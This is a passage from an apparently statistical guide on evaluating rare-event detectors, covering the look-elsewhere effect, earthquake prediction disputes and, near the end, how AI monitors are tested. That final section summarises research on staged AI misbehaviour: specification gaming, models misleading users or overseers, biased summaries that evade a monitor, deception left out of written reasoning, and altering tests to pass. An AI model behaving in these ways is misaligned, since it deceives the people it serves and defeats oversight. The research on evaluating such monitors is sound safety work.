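The look-elsewhere effect is the extra chance of a false success that comes from searching many places. Physicists measure it by dividing the *global* p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed anywhere in the search, by the *local* p-value, the chance of such a result in the place where the signal appeared. This ratio, called the *trials factor*, is about 6 for seven hits at the best of six lags.

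When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, the local p-value was 1.7 in a billion. Grosso and colleagues give the global p-value, which accounts for the whole range of masses searched, as 1.7 in 10 million. The trials factor was therefore about 100, and the evidence was still very strong after this correction.

Masses and lead times are continuous, so there is no list of trials to count. As a rough guide, the factor grows with the range searched divided by the width of the signal. A 30-day range of lead times contains six separate five-day windows but 30 one-day windows, so a claim of a more precise lead time needs a larger correction.

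The results at the other lags also help with this correction. *Self-Calibrating the Look-Elsewhere Effect* (Bayer, Seljak and Robnik, 2021) estimates the trials factor from the smaller peaks in the same data, assuming those peaks are noise. A reader can do something similar by eye. Seven hits at one lag are stronger evidence if the other five lags have two hits each than if two of them have six each. This is a good reason to publish the results for every lag.

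Deciding where the search ends is harder. Grosso and colleagues describe how a graduate student might count only the range of her own analysis, while the head of the experiment could count every analysis the collaboration runs. The same question arises with detectors. If seven hits out of ten came from the best of six lags on the only monitor a company tested, the corrected p-value is 0.01. If the company tested 20 monitors at six lags each and this was the best result, there were 120 trials, and the Šidák correction gives 0.18.

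Particle physicists use the five-sigma rule as a safety margin instead of formally correcting for everything a laboratory does. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for the rule to a 1968 survey by Rosenfeld. He estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so several with odds of 1 in 32,000 should appear by chance each year. Detectors of rare events can seldom meet the five-sigma standard. If alarms cover 22% of the time, for example, even catching nine events out of ten falls short of it.

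Choudalakis says there is no single correct choice of which tests to include in the set. Adding tests lets the analyst notice more kinds of signal, but each signal must then be stronger to count. Grosso and colleagues ask authors to state which definition of "elsewhere" they used, since readers may want to apply a wider one.

### A gamma-ray signal after a gravitational wave

On September 14, 2015, the LIGO detectors recorded the first gravitational wave, GW150914, from the merger of two black holes. Connaughton, Burns and colleagues (2016), in *Fermi GBM Observations of LIGO Gravitational Wave Event GW150914*, searched data from a gamma-ray monitor on the Fermi satellite for the 30 seconds before and after the wave. They found a weak signal that began 0.4 seconds after the wave and lasted about one second. Theorists hadn't predicted detectable gamma rays from such a merger, so there was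 no expected delay to compare with the 0.4 seconds.

To estimate the role of luck, the team ran the same search on about 61 hours of data from around that date and found 27 signals above its threshold. Allowing for uncertainty, it assumed a rate of 0.00016 per second. It then tripled the rate, because the search had tried three energy spectra, which is a Bonferroni correction. The chance of a coincidence now depends on the window:

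| Rule | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Signal within 0.4 seconds, with that limit known beforehand | 2 × 0.4 × 0.00048 | 0.04% |
| Closer signals count for more, within 30 seconds | the same × (1 + ln(30/0.256)) | 0.22% |
| All 60 seconds count equally | 1 − exp(−60 × 0.00048) | 2.8% |

The first row is the result an analyst would get by drawing the window around the signal after seeing it. The team used the second rule, which it had set before LIGO began observing. Allowing every window length between 0.256 and 30 seconds multiplies the chance by a further 5.8. An advantage of this rule is that the result hardly depends on where the search stops. Extending the search to 60 seconds on either side would raise the chance by only 12%, but would nearly double it under the third rule.

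The team published both 0.22% and 2.8%, and each is valid for its own rule. The lower figure merits serious consideration because its rule predates the data. But that rule assumes that a real signal would arrive at almost the same time as the wave, an expectation taken from gamma-ray bursts. A reader who doubts that this applies to black holes has only the 2.8% figure, which is weak evidence for something so unexpected.

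Neither figure accounts for the other instruments, and dozens of telescopes took part in the follow-up. If 25 of them had run independent searches, at least one would have found a chance coincidence at the 2.8% level about half the time, and at the 0.22% level about 5% of the time. *Fermi-LAT Observations of the LIGO event GW150914* (2016), which covers the satellite's other instrument, reports a p-value of about 0.05 for its best candidate after counting trials and describes it as very likely unrelated to the event.

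Other researchers questioned whether the signal came from space. A detector on the INTEGRAL satellite that might have picked it up recorded nothing above background. Greiner, Burgess and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the Fermi data in *On the Fermi GBM event 0.4 sec after GW 150914*, using statistics designed for low counts, and concluded that the signal was consistent with a background fluctuation.

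Connaughton, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *On the interpretation of the Fermi GBM transient*, replied that this reanalysis used only two of the monitor's 14 detectors and assumed a direction that the monitor's own data ruled out. They also argued that the chance of coincidence didn't depend on the disputed analysis, since they had measured how often such signals occur. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the calculation already allows for background fluctuations. A fluctuation that falls 0.4 seconds after a gravitational wave is the coincidence whose chance is 0.22% or 2.8%.

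### Splitting the events

An author can avoid these calculations by choosing the window on some of the events and testing it on the others. The seizure researchers did this when they chose each patient's window on the first three seizures and measured performance on later ones. The result needs no correction if the test uses a single window and the two sets of events are independent.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power when events are few. Suppose the author uses the first five breakdowns to choose a lag and the last five to test it. With alarms covering 22% of the time, three hits out of five have a p-value of 0.075, so the detector needs four to reach significance. A detector with a true detection rate of 70% would get at least four 53% of the time. If the author instead used all ten breakdowns and applied the Bonferroni correction for six lags, the same detector would reach the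 required seven hits 65% of the time. The first five breakdowns may also point to the wrong lag, which would further reduce the detector's chance of passing the test.

The false-alarm rate is much less affected, because most records contain plenty of event-free time. A team with few events can therefore set its threshold on one part of the event-free data, check the false-alarm rate on another, and save the events for the test.

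The two parts must also be independent. If a cluster of break-ins spans the dividing line, the second part contains events much like those used to choose the window. The author should fix the division before looking at the results, because trying several divisions and reporting the best is also selection after the fact.

### Looking again as events arrive

A team that runs a detector live will want to check its record as events come in, and each check is another chance of a false success. Suppose the alarms cover 22% of the time, and the team calculates the p-value after every breakdown and announces success as soon as it falls below 0.05. Two hits from the first two breakdowns would be enough. Over ten breakdowns, a detector with no skill would have about an 11% chance of being announced as a success. Clinical trials deal with this by planning a few interim checks in advance, each with a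 stricter threshold.

*E-values* allow the team to check as often as it likes. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the detector has no skill. The team can construct one as a bet, starting with $1 and betting that the detection rate is 50%, against the 22% (0.2212 before rounding) expected by luck. Each hit multiplies the money by 0.50/0.2212, or about 2.26, and each miss multiplies it by 0.50/0.7788, or about 0.64. If the detector has no skill, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and claim success at the 5% level as soon as it has $20, even if it didn't plan when to look.

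After ten breakdowns, five hits would leave about $6 and six would leave about $23. Five hits would have been enough in a single test planned for the end, so being free to keep checking requires one more. The guarantee also requires that each new breakdown have a 22% chance of a hit by luck, regardless of what came before, which fails if breakdowns cluster. The team also has to choose the 50% beforehand. A poor choice makes the money grow more slowly but doesn't make false successes more likely.

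E-values can also handle several windows. The team divides its dollar equally among the six lags and adds up the winnings, which works even if the lags are related. Seven hits out of ten at one lag would turn a full dollar into about $80, but they turn a sixth of a dollar into about $13. If the other lags do no better than luck, the total stays below $20, even though the Bonferroni correction gives the same record a p-value of 0.01. Grosso and colleagues see little reason to use e-values when the data are complete and the analysis is planned. E-values are most useful for a detector that keeps running.

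### What no correction can repair

Every correction needs a list of what the author tried, or would have tried, but often nobody kept one. A reader can still work out how many trials would explain the result. Seven hits out of ten survive a Bonferroni correction for up to 30 trials, fewer than the 36 analyses in the earlier example, while ten out of ten would survive more than 100,000. The reader can then judge how fragile a result is, but still doesn't know how many trials to correct for.

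Some choices are also impossible to repeat on scrambled data. A program that tries six lags 10,000 times still can't repeat the judgement of an engineer who chose a lag after glancing at a plot. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Alvarez's Nobel lecture about GAME, a program physicists used to test this kind of judgement. It hid a real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. A team could run the same test with plots of alarms, although a person can look at only a limited number.

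The definition of the event is harder to correct for. Suppose a team studies ten incidents, notices that its monitor reacted to attempted break-ins as well as successful ones, and then defines the event to include attempts. Scrambling the alarms keeps that definition, so it doesn't account for the different definition the team might have chosen after seeing the scrambled records. If the team had written down other definitions, it could include them in the search. But if it arrived at the definition by reading the incidents, nobody can know which definition it would have chosen after reading different ones.

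The same is true of a monitor designed around those incidents. Splitting the ten incidents afterwards doesn't help, because all ten shaped the design. The team needs incidents that happened after it finalized the definition and the monitor.

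## Earthquake methods judged afterwards and tested forward

In the 1990s, seismologists argued over VAN, a Greek method of earthquake prediction. Critics and supporters scored the same predictions and reached opposite conclusions, largely because nobody had defined success beforehand. The developers of two other methods, RTP and M8, put most of their alarms on record before the outcome was known, which settled some of these questions but not all.

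### What VAN predicted

The VAN method is named after Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, three physicists at the University of Athens. From 1981 they reported low-frequency electric signals in the ground before earthquakes in Greece, and in 1984 they claimed a one-to-one correspondence between the signals and the earthquakes. Each prediction gave a magnitude and a place, stated as a distance and compass direction from a reference station such as Athens. The directions were so coarse that they left an error of about 60 km either way at 300 km from the station.

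The argument centres on 32 predictions from January 1987 to November 1989, which Varotsos and Lazaridou published in 1991 as a complete list. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, found several rules for success in that one paper:

| Rule | Versions in the 1991 paper |
|---|---|
| Time from prediction to earthquake | up to 11 days, or up to 22 |
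| Distance from the predicted place | up to 30 km, or up to 120 km |
| Magnitude error | up to 0.7, measured from the prediction or from the earthquake |
| Smallest earthquake that counts | no minimum, or a minimum between 5.0 and 6.0 |
| Region | a large part of Greece, or only the places where the method is sensitive |

Five years later the VAN group changed its rules again, according to Kagan (1996) in *VAN earthquake predictions*. It now wanted an alarm to last 11 days after a single signal, 22 days after a series of signals and "of the order of 1 month" after a gradual change in the electric field. Only earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more counted. The group mentioned distance limits of 30 km and 50 km without choosing between them.

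### The critics' counts

Mulargia and Gasperini left out three predictions, two because they gave no magnitude and one because it was too small for the earthquake catalogue. They then scored the other 29 under every version of the rules. With no minimum magnitude, the number of correct predictions was:

| | Within 30 km | Within 120 km |
|---|---|---|
| Within 11 days | 1 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Within 22 days | 4 of 29 | 28 of 29 |

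The success rate of the same predictions is therefore 3% or 97%, depending on the tolerances. Twenty of the 29 predictions named two alternative places and magnitudes, and Mulargia and Gasperini generously accepted either. Even so, the lowest p-value under any version of the rules was 0.17, for earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in the sensitive places, where VAN had predicted two of the four. They concluded that luck could explain VAN's successes.

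They also looked for predictions that came *after* a matching earthquake. Within 11 days and 30 km, one prediction came before a matching earthquake and nine came after. This suggests that the VAN group, or its instruments, was reacting to earthquakes. But the critics had searched many combinations too. When they measured the magnitude error from the prediction, only one of their 40 backward comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and that one involved two predictions. The finding needed to be tested on new data, and Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *VAN*, applied the same rules to the predictions of 1990 to 1992, changing only the region, which they made smaller to match VAN's reduced network. They found no significant association with later earthquakes, but the predictions again tended to follow earthquakes.

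Kagan applied the 1996 rules, with a distance limit of 100 km, to 28 of the predictions. He left out the only prediction with a one-month alarm because "of the order of" a month is too vague to score. He then ran the date-shuffling test described earlier, with a million shuffles.

| Test | Successes | Expected by luck | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek catalogue | 7 of 36 earthquakes | 3.3 | 0.036 |
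| Greek catalogue, narrow definition of aftershocks | 6 of 30 | 2.5 | 0.033 |
| Greek catalogue, broad definition of aftershocks | 3 of 27 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| US catalogue | 6 of 33 | not stated | 0.12 |

The VAN group adjusted the rules after all these earthquakes had occurred, which weakens what looks like modest evidence for VAN in the first row. Some of the seven successes only just satisfy the rules. One earthquake came 21.5 days after the prediction, under a 22-day limit, and another missed the predicted magnitude by exactly 0.7. Three were between 47 and 50 km from the predicted place. All seven would still count under a 50 km limit, but only two under a 30 km limit.

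Kagan also tried a rule that needs no electrical measurements. It raises an alarm near every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and the alarm's duration and distance grow with the magnitude. This rule also had seven successes, against 2.2 expected by luck (p = 0.004). The comparison isn't clean, since Kagan tuned two parameters on the same earthquakes and raised 46 alarms. However, VAN's rules had at least six adjustable parameters, and VAN was no more successful than a rule that uses only the clustering of earthquakes.

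### The replies from VAN's side

Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, answered that four independent studies of the same three years had found a success rate far beyond chance. The best-known, by Hamada (1993), credited VAN with predicting 6 of 12 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. It counted half of VAN's predictions as correct, calculated a probability gain of 4, and rejected chance as an explanation with 99.8% confidence.

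Kagan objects that Hamada granted VAN an exception to the rules and that another favourable study, by Shnirman and colleagues, varied at least the magnitude cut-off, the alarm duration and the catalogue. He also notes that the VAN group faulted Mulargia and Gasperini for using a single alarm length for all predictions, but seemed to accept the results of Hamada and of Shnirman and colleagues, who had done the same with alarms of 22 and 42 days.

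The best reply from VAN's side is that the critics' requirements would make even a perfect method look poor. *A review on the statistical significance of VAN predictions* applies those requirements to an imaginary method that predicts every earthquake above a certain size and never raises a false alarm. The method then appears to predict only 23% of earthquakes, and its signals appear to come after the event. The VAN group added that the 1992 test could make even perfect predictions look like luck, and that it ignored the limited area each prediction covered.

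The published tables confirm this objection. Mulargia and Gasperini's expected number of lucky hits is the number of predictions, times the number of earthquakes, times the share of the period that one alarm covers. For five predictions, 19 earthquakes and a 22-day alarm in a period of 1,065 days, that is 5 × 19 × 22/1,065, or 1.96. The calculation leaves out the distance limit, so the expected number for the large region is the same at 30 km as at 120 km, although the larger circle has 16 times the area. Suppose a perfect method issued one prediction for each of 100 earthquakes in the period, always with the right place and an 11-day window. The formula would give 103 expected lucky hits, so a score of 100 out of 100 would look like chance.

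Mulargia and Gasperini also restricted the region to the places VAN had named, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. An earthquake near one predicted place still counts as a possible lucky hit for a prediction about another, so their p-values are too high, and the 1992 test can't show that VAN had no skill. Kagan's test avoids this flaw because it keeps each earthquake at its actual location.

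The VAN group also pointed out that its detection rate rose with magnitude, from 22% for earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.0 to 60% for those of at least 5.8. The 60% is three earthquakes out of five, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%, although useful precursors might well show such a rise.

### Disagreements about facts and about chance

Some of the dispute was about what VAN had predicted and whether it had happened, including which predictions to include, which catalogue's magnitudes to use and whether an earthquake 49 km away was close enough. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, complain of "chronic fuzziness" in the wording of the predictions, which often allowed more than one reading. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, write that one of the key issues in the debate was which events VAN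 had successfully predicted. Written definitions agreed in 1986 would have settled nearly all of these disagreements.

The rest of the dispute was about the null model. Even people who agree on all seven successes can disagree about how many an unskilled forecaster would have had. Stark (1996), in *A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions*, warns that the answer is sensitive to the assumed model of how earthquakes occur. In Kagan's results, changing one parameter in the definition of an aftershock moved the p-value from 0.033 to 0.35, so he recommends agreeing on the definition in advance.

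VAN failed when tested on its new predictions from 1990 to 1992. This test is the best evidence in these papers because the critics had fixed their rules by then. But the critics chose those rules themselves, and if they also kept their 1992 formula, the test was too strict. Kagan thought there could still be a real connection between the predictions and earthquakes, but only a weak one.

### RTP: 29 alarms and four arguments

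Reverse Tracing of Precursors, or RTP, is a computer algorithm that looks for warning patterns in the record of smaller earthquakes. It works in two steps:

1. The algorithm removes aftershocks and links the remaining earthquakes into chains, in which each is close to another in space and time. It keeps only chains that have several earthquakes and extend over a large area.
2. Around each chain, it calculates eight measures of unusual activity, such as more frequent or more tightly clustered earthquakes, over several time windows. If many of the 64 resulting thresholds are exceeded, it declares an alarm for the area, usually for nine months.

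The developers began a forward experiment in 2003 and from 2004 emailed their alarms to colleagues. *Risk and return* (Zechar and Zhuang, 2010) evaluated the 29 alarms issued in five regions up to early 2009. Fourteen earthquakes were large enough to count as targets. Seven fell outside every alarm, three fell clearly inside one, and the other four are disputed, so the detection rate is at most 50%.

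Zechar and Zhuang scored the alarms as bets. For each alarm, they estimated from past earthquakes the probability *p* that a target would occur there by chance within the alarm period. A false alarm costs one credit and a hit earns (1 − *p*)/*p* credits, so a forecaster with no skill breaks even on average. With *p* = 2.3%, for example, a hit earns about 43 credits. Four alarms caused trouble:

| Alarm | Problem | Credits if it counts as a hit |
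|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2003 | the announcement gave no magnitude range or duration | 2.4 |
| California, 2003 | the memo gave no time window or definition of the target | 43.1 |
| Italy, 2004 | the earthquake had magnitude 5.7 on one scale, but 5.2 on the scale named in the alarm, which required 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Japan, 2005 | earthquake data arrived late, so the developers declared the alarm after the earthquake | 37.4 |

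If all four count as hits, RTP has six hits in 29 alarms and gains 84.4 credits. Simulated gamblers bet for or against each alarm at random according to the same probabilities, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them did better. Under the strict reading, Zechar and Zhuang drop three of these four alarms and count the Italian one as false. RTP then has two hits in 26 alarms and loses 4.15 credits, and about 94% of the simulated gamblers did better.

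Almost all of the difference comes from two hits in places where large earthquakes are rare. The difference is less dramatic in a simple count of hits. Under the generous reading, the alarms' probabilities add up to 2.3 expected hits, and six or more hits have a p-value of about 0.02 if the alarms are independent. Under the strict reading, 1.9 hits are expected, and two or more have a p-value of about 0.6 on the same assumption. RTP's claim to skill therefore depends on at least some of the disputed alarms.

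Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, object that the gambling simulation tests the wrong thing. It keeps the real earthquakes and randomises the bets, so it shows whether randomly cancelling some of RTP's alarms would have been better, not how often RTP's own alarms would do as well if the earthquakes were random. Molchan and Romashkova consider any statistical verdict on RTP premature with so few target earthquakes, and they are probably right.

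### M8: the long test

M8 is an older algorithm that aims to predict earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. It covers 262 overlapping circles, each with a radius of 668 km, along the main earthquake belts. Every six months, its developers use the record of past earthquakes to decide which circles are under alarm. They have done this in real time since 1992, and according to Zhang and colleagues the test is still running.

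Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, mentions an early claim that M8 had predicted 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms covering 20% of the space and time, a gain of 4.4. He warned that much of this gain could come from placing alarms where earthquakes are common. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, weighted each place by its earthquake rate and looked at the real-time predictions from 1992 to 2009. M8 had predicted 10 of 18 earthquakes with an alarm fraction of 32.5%, a gain of 1.7. The two records cover different regions and magnitudes, so not all of the drop is due to forward testing.

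The p-value for 10 out of 18 is 0.037, but it depends on several decisions:

| Decision | Hits | Alarm fraction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8.0 to just under 8.5 | 10 of 18 | 32.5% | 0.037 |
| The same, with a cautious estimate of the alarm fraction | 10 of 18 | 35.4% | 0.064 |
| The same, without adjusting for regional differences in the share of large earthquakes | 10 of 18 | 38.8% | 0.11 |
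| Magnitude 8.0 to just under 8.7 | 11 of 21 | 32.5% | 0.047 |
| Magnitude 8.0 to just under 8.5, plus a 1995 earthquake later revised from 8.0 to 7.9 | 11 of 19 | 32.5% | 0.020 |

The p-values in the third and last rows follow from the binomial formula. The alarm fraction is uncertain because very large earthquakes are too rare for their rate in each circle to be measured, so Molchan and Romashkova estimate that rate from smaller earthquakes. In three regions, small earthquakes are unusually common compared with large ones, and M8 had many alarms in two of these regions. Unless the analyst corrects for this, those alarms seem to cover more of the danger than they do.

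The upper magnitude limit is more worrying, because M8's rules had never specified one. Researchers argued only after the giant Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 that it was outside the range M8 was designed for. They had a physical reason, since M8 adjusts the size of its circles to the size of the target earthquake, and a magnitude 9 earthquake would need a circle comparable to a hemisphere. With no upper limit, the Sumatra earthquake would count as a miss, and M8's record would be 11 out of 22, with a p-value of 0.067.

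The scoring rule also affects the p-value. When Molchan and Romashkova scored M8 with several versions of the betting method, the p-value ranged from about 0.015 to 0.05. When they lowered the estimated probability for a single successful alarm from 15% to 5%, the p-value fell from 0.07 to 0.015 under Zechar and Zhuang's version of the score with the wider magnitude range.

M8 probably has some skill. But its alarm areas are more than 1,300 km across, and Molchan and Romashkova admit that it would be hard to find a user for such alarms.

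### How to run a forward test

Jackson's paper gives an example of a testable prediction: an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more, within stated latitudes and longitudes around California, less than 20 km deep, in 1996. The prediction specifies one catalogue for the magnitude and another for the location and depth, both in the version current on July 1, 1997, and sets all times in Greenwich Mean Time. VAN, RTP and M8 all had problems because they lacked such details. Jackson's requirements and these trials suggest the following procedure.

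1. **Freeze the method.** Nobody may change the code or its parameters during the test. Zechar and Zhuang found RTP difficult to reproduce from its publications and couldn't easily tell whether its settings had changed. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing project, avoids this by running the forecasters' code in its own centres.
2. **State every alarm in numbers.** An alarm needs a start, an end, an area and both a lower and an upper limit on the size of the event.
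3. **Deposit every alarm before the outcome.** An outsider should keep a dated copy of each alarm. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method*, also asks for documentation of all previous alarms, since a list of successes alone is useless. A late alarm doesn't count, even if the delay was somebody else's fault.
4. **Name the data source.** Agencies revise magnitudes, so the rules must say which catalogue counts, and in which version.
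5. **Name the judge, the reference model and the score.** The judge should have no stake in the method. Romashkova, who helped evaluate M8, had earlier published with its developers. Zechar and Zhuang were independent, but they acknowledge that their scoring procedure dates from after the start of the RTP experiment.
6. **Set the end.** The test should stop on a given date or after a given number of events, and the forecaster should say beforehand which result would count as failure.
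7. **Allow no exceptions.** If a case is unclear under the written rules, the judge can publish the result both ways, as Zechar and Zhuang did, but the strict reading should be the official one.

The sixth step is easy to neglect. In the 1980s, seismologists estimated a 95% probability of an earthquake near Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993. No qualifying earthquake occurred. Jackson says most of the scientists involved then modified the parameters and kept the theory.

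He suggests setting two limits before the test, one for rejecting chance and one for rejecting the forecaster's claim. Suppose the maker of a breakdown detector claims a detection rate of 70%, with alarms covering 22% of the time. After ten breakdowns, five or more hits would reject chance at the 5% level, and four or fewer would reject the claim. After five breakdowns, it would take at least four hits to reject chance and at most one to reject the claim, so two or three hits would reject neither.

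A prediction can have good rules and still be likely to come true by luck. Earthquakes that fit Jackson's example prediction for California occur about 1.5 times a year, so the prediction had a 78% chance of succeeding by luck.

### Waiting for enough events

M8 is tested on the largest earthquakes worldwide, and only about one a year qualifies. After 18 years, one more earthquake would have moved the cautious p-value from 0.064 to 0.038 if M8 had predicted it, or to 0.094 if M8 had missed it. If M8's true detection rate is 56%, the test needs roughly 27 earthquakes for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and about 43 for the same chance of a p-value below 0.01. At the current rate, collecting them would take about 27 or 43 years. A test confined to Parkfield, where an earthquake occurs about every 22 years, would take more than two centuries to collect ten.

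Forecasters can gather enough earthquakes to test a method sooner by pooling many places, as M8 does, but the same rules then have to work everywhere. They can also test the method on smaller earthquakes. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are roughly ten times as common as those of magnitude 8 or more, so a test that needed ten years of data would need about one. However, success with smaller earthquakes is only indirect evidence about large ones, and M8 uses different parameters for different sizes.

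Narrowing the alarms does most to reduce the number of hits needed to rule out luck. If an alarm has a 1% chance of a lucky hit, two hits from two alarms have a p-value of 0.0001, whereas M8 would need about eight hits in a row to reach the same p-value. Few methods can be that specific. RTP's Californian alarm of 2003 came close, with a 2.3% chance of a lucky hit. An earthquake followed, but it didn't count because the memo lacked a necessary sentence.

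### When acting on an alarm prevents the event

Evacuating a city doesn't stop an earthquake, so seismologists can still check whether the alarm was right. In other fields, acting on an alarm can prevent the event, which makes a correct alarm look false. This can happen when an engineer replaces a bearing, a doctor treats a patient early, or a company halts an AI agent before it does any harm.

Suppose ten breakdowns will happen unless someone prevents them, and a detector raises 20 alarms, seven of them correct. The engineers act on every alarm and prevent six of the seven. Four breakdowns still occur, three without an alarm and one with. The measured detection rate is then 25% instead of the true 70%, and the measured precision is 5% instead of 35%. A worthless detector can just as easily look good, because its owner can describe every false alarm as a disaster averted, and no one can disprove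 this from the record of breakdowns.

One solution is to record the alarms without showing them to anyone, as Dutta and colleagues did with their sepsis scores. This gives a clean test, but it is hard to justify when the event is dangerous and people have good reason to believe the alarms. In less serious cases, the engineers could toss a coin for each alarm and act on only about half of them. If breakdowns follow 8 of the 20 alarms they leave alone and 2 of the 20 they act on, precision is about 40% and the repairs prevent about three quarters of the breakdowns.

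If every alarm must be acted on, the team can test the detector against an earlier stage of the event. It might define the event as a crack of at least 2 mm in the bearing, and have someone who doesn't know about the alarms inspect every part that the engineers remove. The inspector also needs parts removed at routine services, when there was no alarm, so that the team can learn how many cracks the detector missed. This test can show that the detector finds damaged bearings, but not how many of them would have failed.

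## Finding dangerous cases on which to test an AI detector

Seismologists have to wait for earthquakes, but people who test AI monitors can produce dangerous cases themselves, and usually they have to. Harmless runs are plentiful, so anyone with access to real traffic can measure the false-alarm rate. Dangerous runs may come once in 10,000 or less often, and an unreleased model has produced none in real use. Evaluators therefore measure the detection rate on constructed cases, and it may not hold for real ones. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) measures how the miss rate of one such monitor varies with the way evaluators stage the dangerous behaviour.

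### How testers make dangerous cases

The simplest way to produce dangerous test cases is to tell a model to play somebody with something to hide. Testers can also train a model to misbehave, or build a situation that tempts it to misbehave without being told to.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour for *AutoMonitor-Bench* and paired each with a harmless response to the same request. To produce examples of a model giving in to outside influence, they added a misleading hint to a question with a known answer. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it, which excludes ordinary mistakes. Other examples show *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring but not its purpose. For these, they planted a loophole and kept a case only if two experts agreed that the model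 had exploited it.

These checks make the labels more trustworthy, but they exclude every case on which the experts disagree. Yang and colleagues left these cases out on purpose, because gaming is often hard to tell from incompetence in unstaged failures. Real traffic includes the unclear cases, so a monitor will probably do worse there than on the benchmark.

They also trained a small open model as a monitor on 153,581 labelled examples. Some were harmless, and the others showed misbehaviour that is fairly easy to produce. The model got better at recognising similar misbehaviour, but it didn't reliably get better at recognising new kinds.

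### Cases that may not be deception

Some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to label even when testers control everything. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label confidently. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and testers may not be able to determine either from a transcript.

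A habit can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change what the other party seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

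Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The monitor did not catch this. Given such narrow training, Smith and colleagues guess that the model acquired a reflex without any plan to mislead.

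Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security incident under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added narration about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher, though Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may have made that guess more likely.

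A widely used insider-trading test has the same weakness. A model plays a trading bot, may act on an illegal tip, and then has a chance to lie to its boss. If the model was only role-playing when it lied, a deception detector is right not to flag the lie, but the test counts this as a miss.

Each prompt in another dataset contains a question about viruses and a statement that the correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. The model is allowed to reply only with a letter. A wrong letter may not be a lie, even though it looks like one told for a good reason. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this test, which its makers have since revised, Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to deceive the user.

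Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was hard to talk Gemini out of this identity. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and after the MASK prompts, asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked. So "I am Qwen" may have been a sincere mistake. If so, a tester who treats any statement the model contradicts elsewhere as a lie would mislabel it.

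### Workarounds, and the case for staged tests

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | such statements are easier to produce | the tester still has to know what the model believes |
| Take the label from the model's written reasoning | a stated intention to deceive is clear evidence | deception that the model doesn't write out counts as honest |
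| Train a known belief or lie into the model | the tester knows what the training was meant to do | the training may produce only a reflex, or fail to change the belief |
| Collect cases from real use | a model's actions can contradict its statements | there are more possible explanations for each case |
| Build the detector on simple cases and hope it works on others | this has often succeeded in machine learning | nobody can check without the missing cases |

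Labels based on a model's written reasoning are a particular problem when testing monitors that read the same reasoning. Every positive case then contains an openly stated intention, so a monitor can get a perfect score just by recognising such statements. Smith and colleagues accept these labels for the models of 2025 because those models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan, but more capable models may not need to write one.

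They still defend the existing benchmarks as highly valuable first steps. They object that nobody can yet show that detectors built on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that such detectors will fail. Even a bad result on staged cases is hard to interpret, because the deception in those cases may be only a reflex, and a detector that caught every real strategy might not flag reflexes. They therefore suggest building detectors for specific behaviours that current models do show, such as altering software tests to pass them.

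That advice fits the requirement that an outsider be able to check the event. An investigator can establish that an agent entered another company's servers without deciding what the agent believed, so a team should define its event by an action when it can. Staged break-ins may still differ from real ones in ways that affect a monitor's performance, but their labels are sound.

### Errors in labels and onsets

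On large test sets, another language model often checks whether an event occurred. In the study of repetitive loops described earlier, De Negri and colleagues had a model judge the responses that reached the length limit and quote the place where the loop began. Four human reviewers then checked the model's work on the test data.

| Model that produced the responses | Loop labels confirmed | Onset kept |
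|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 139 of 143 (97%) | 74% |
| Llama | 417 of 424 (98%) | 92% |
| Mistral | 444 of 450 (99%) | 87% |

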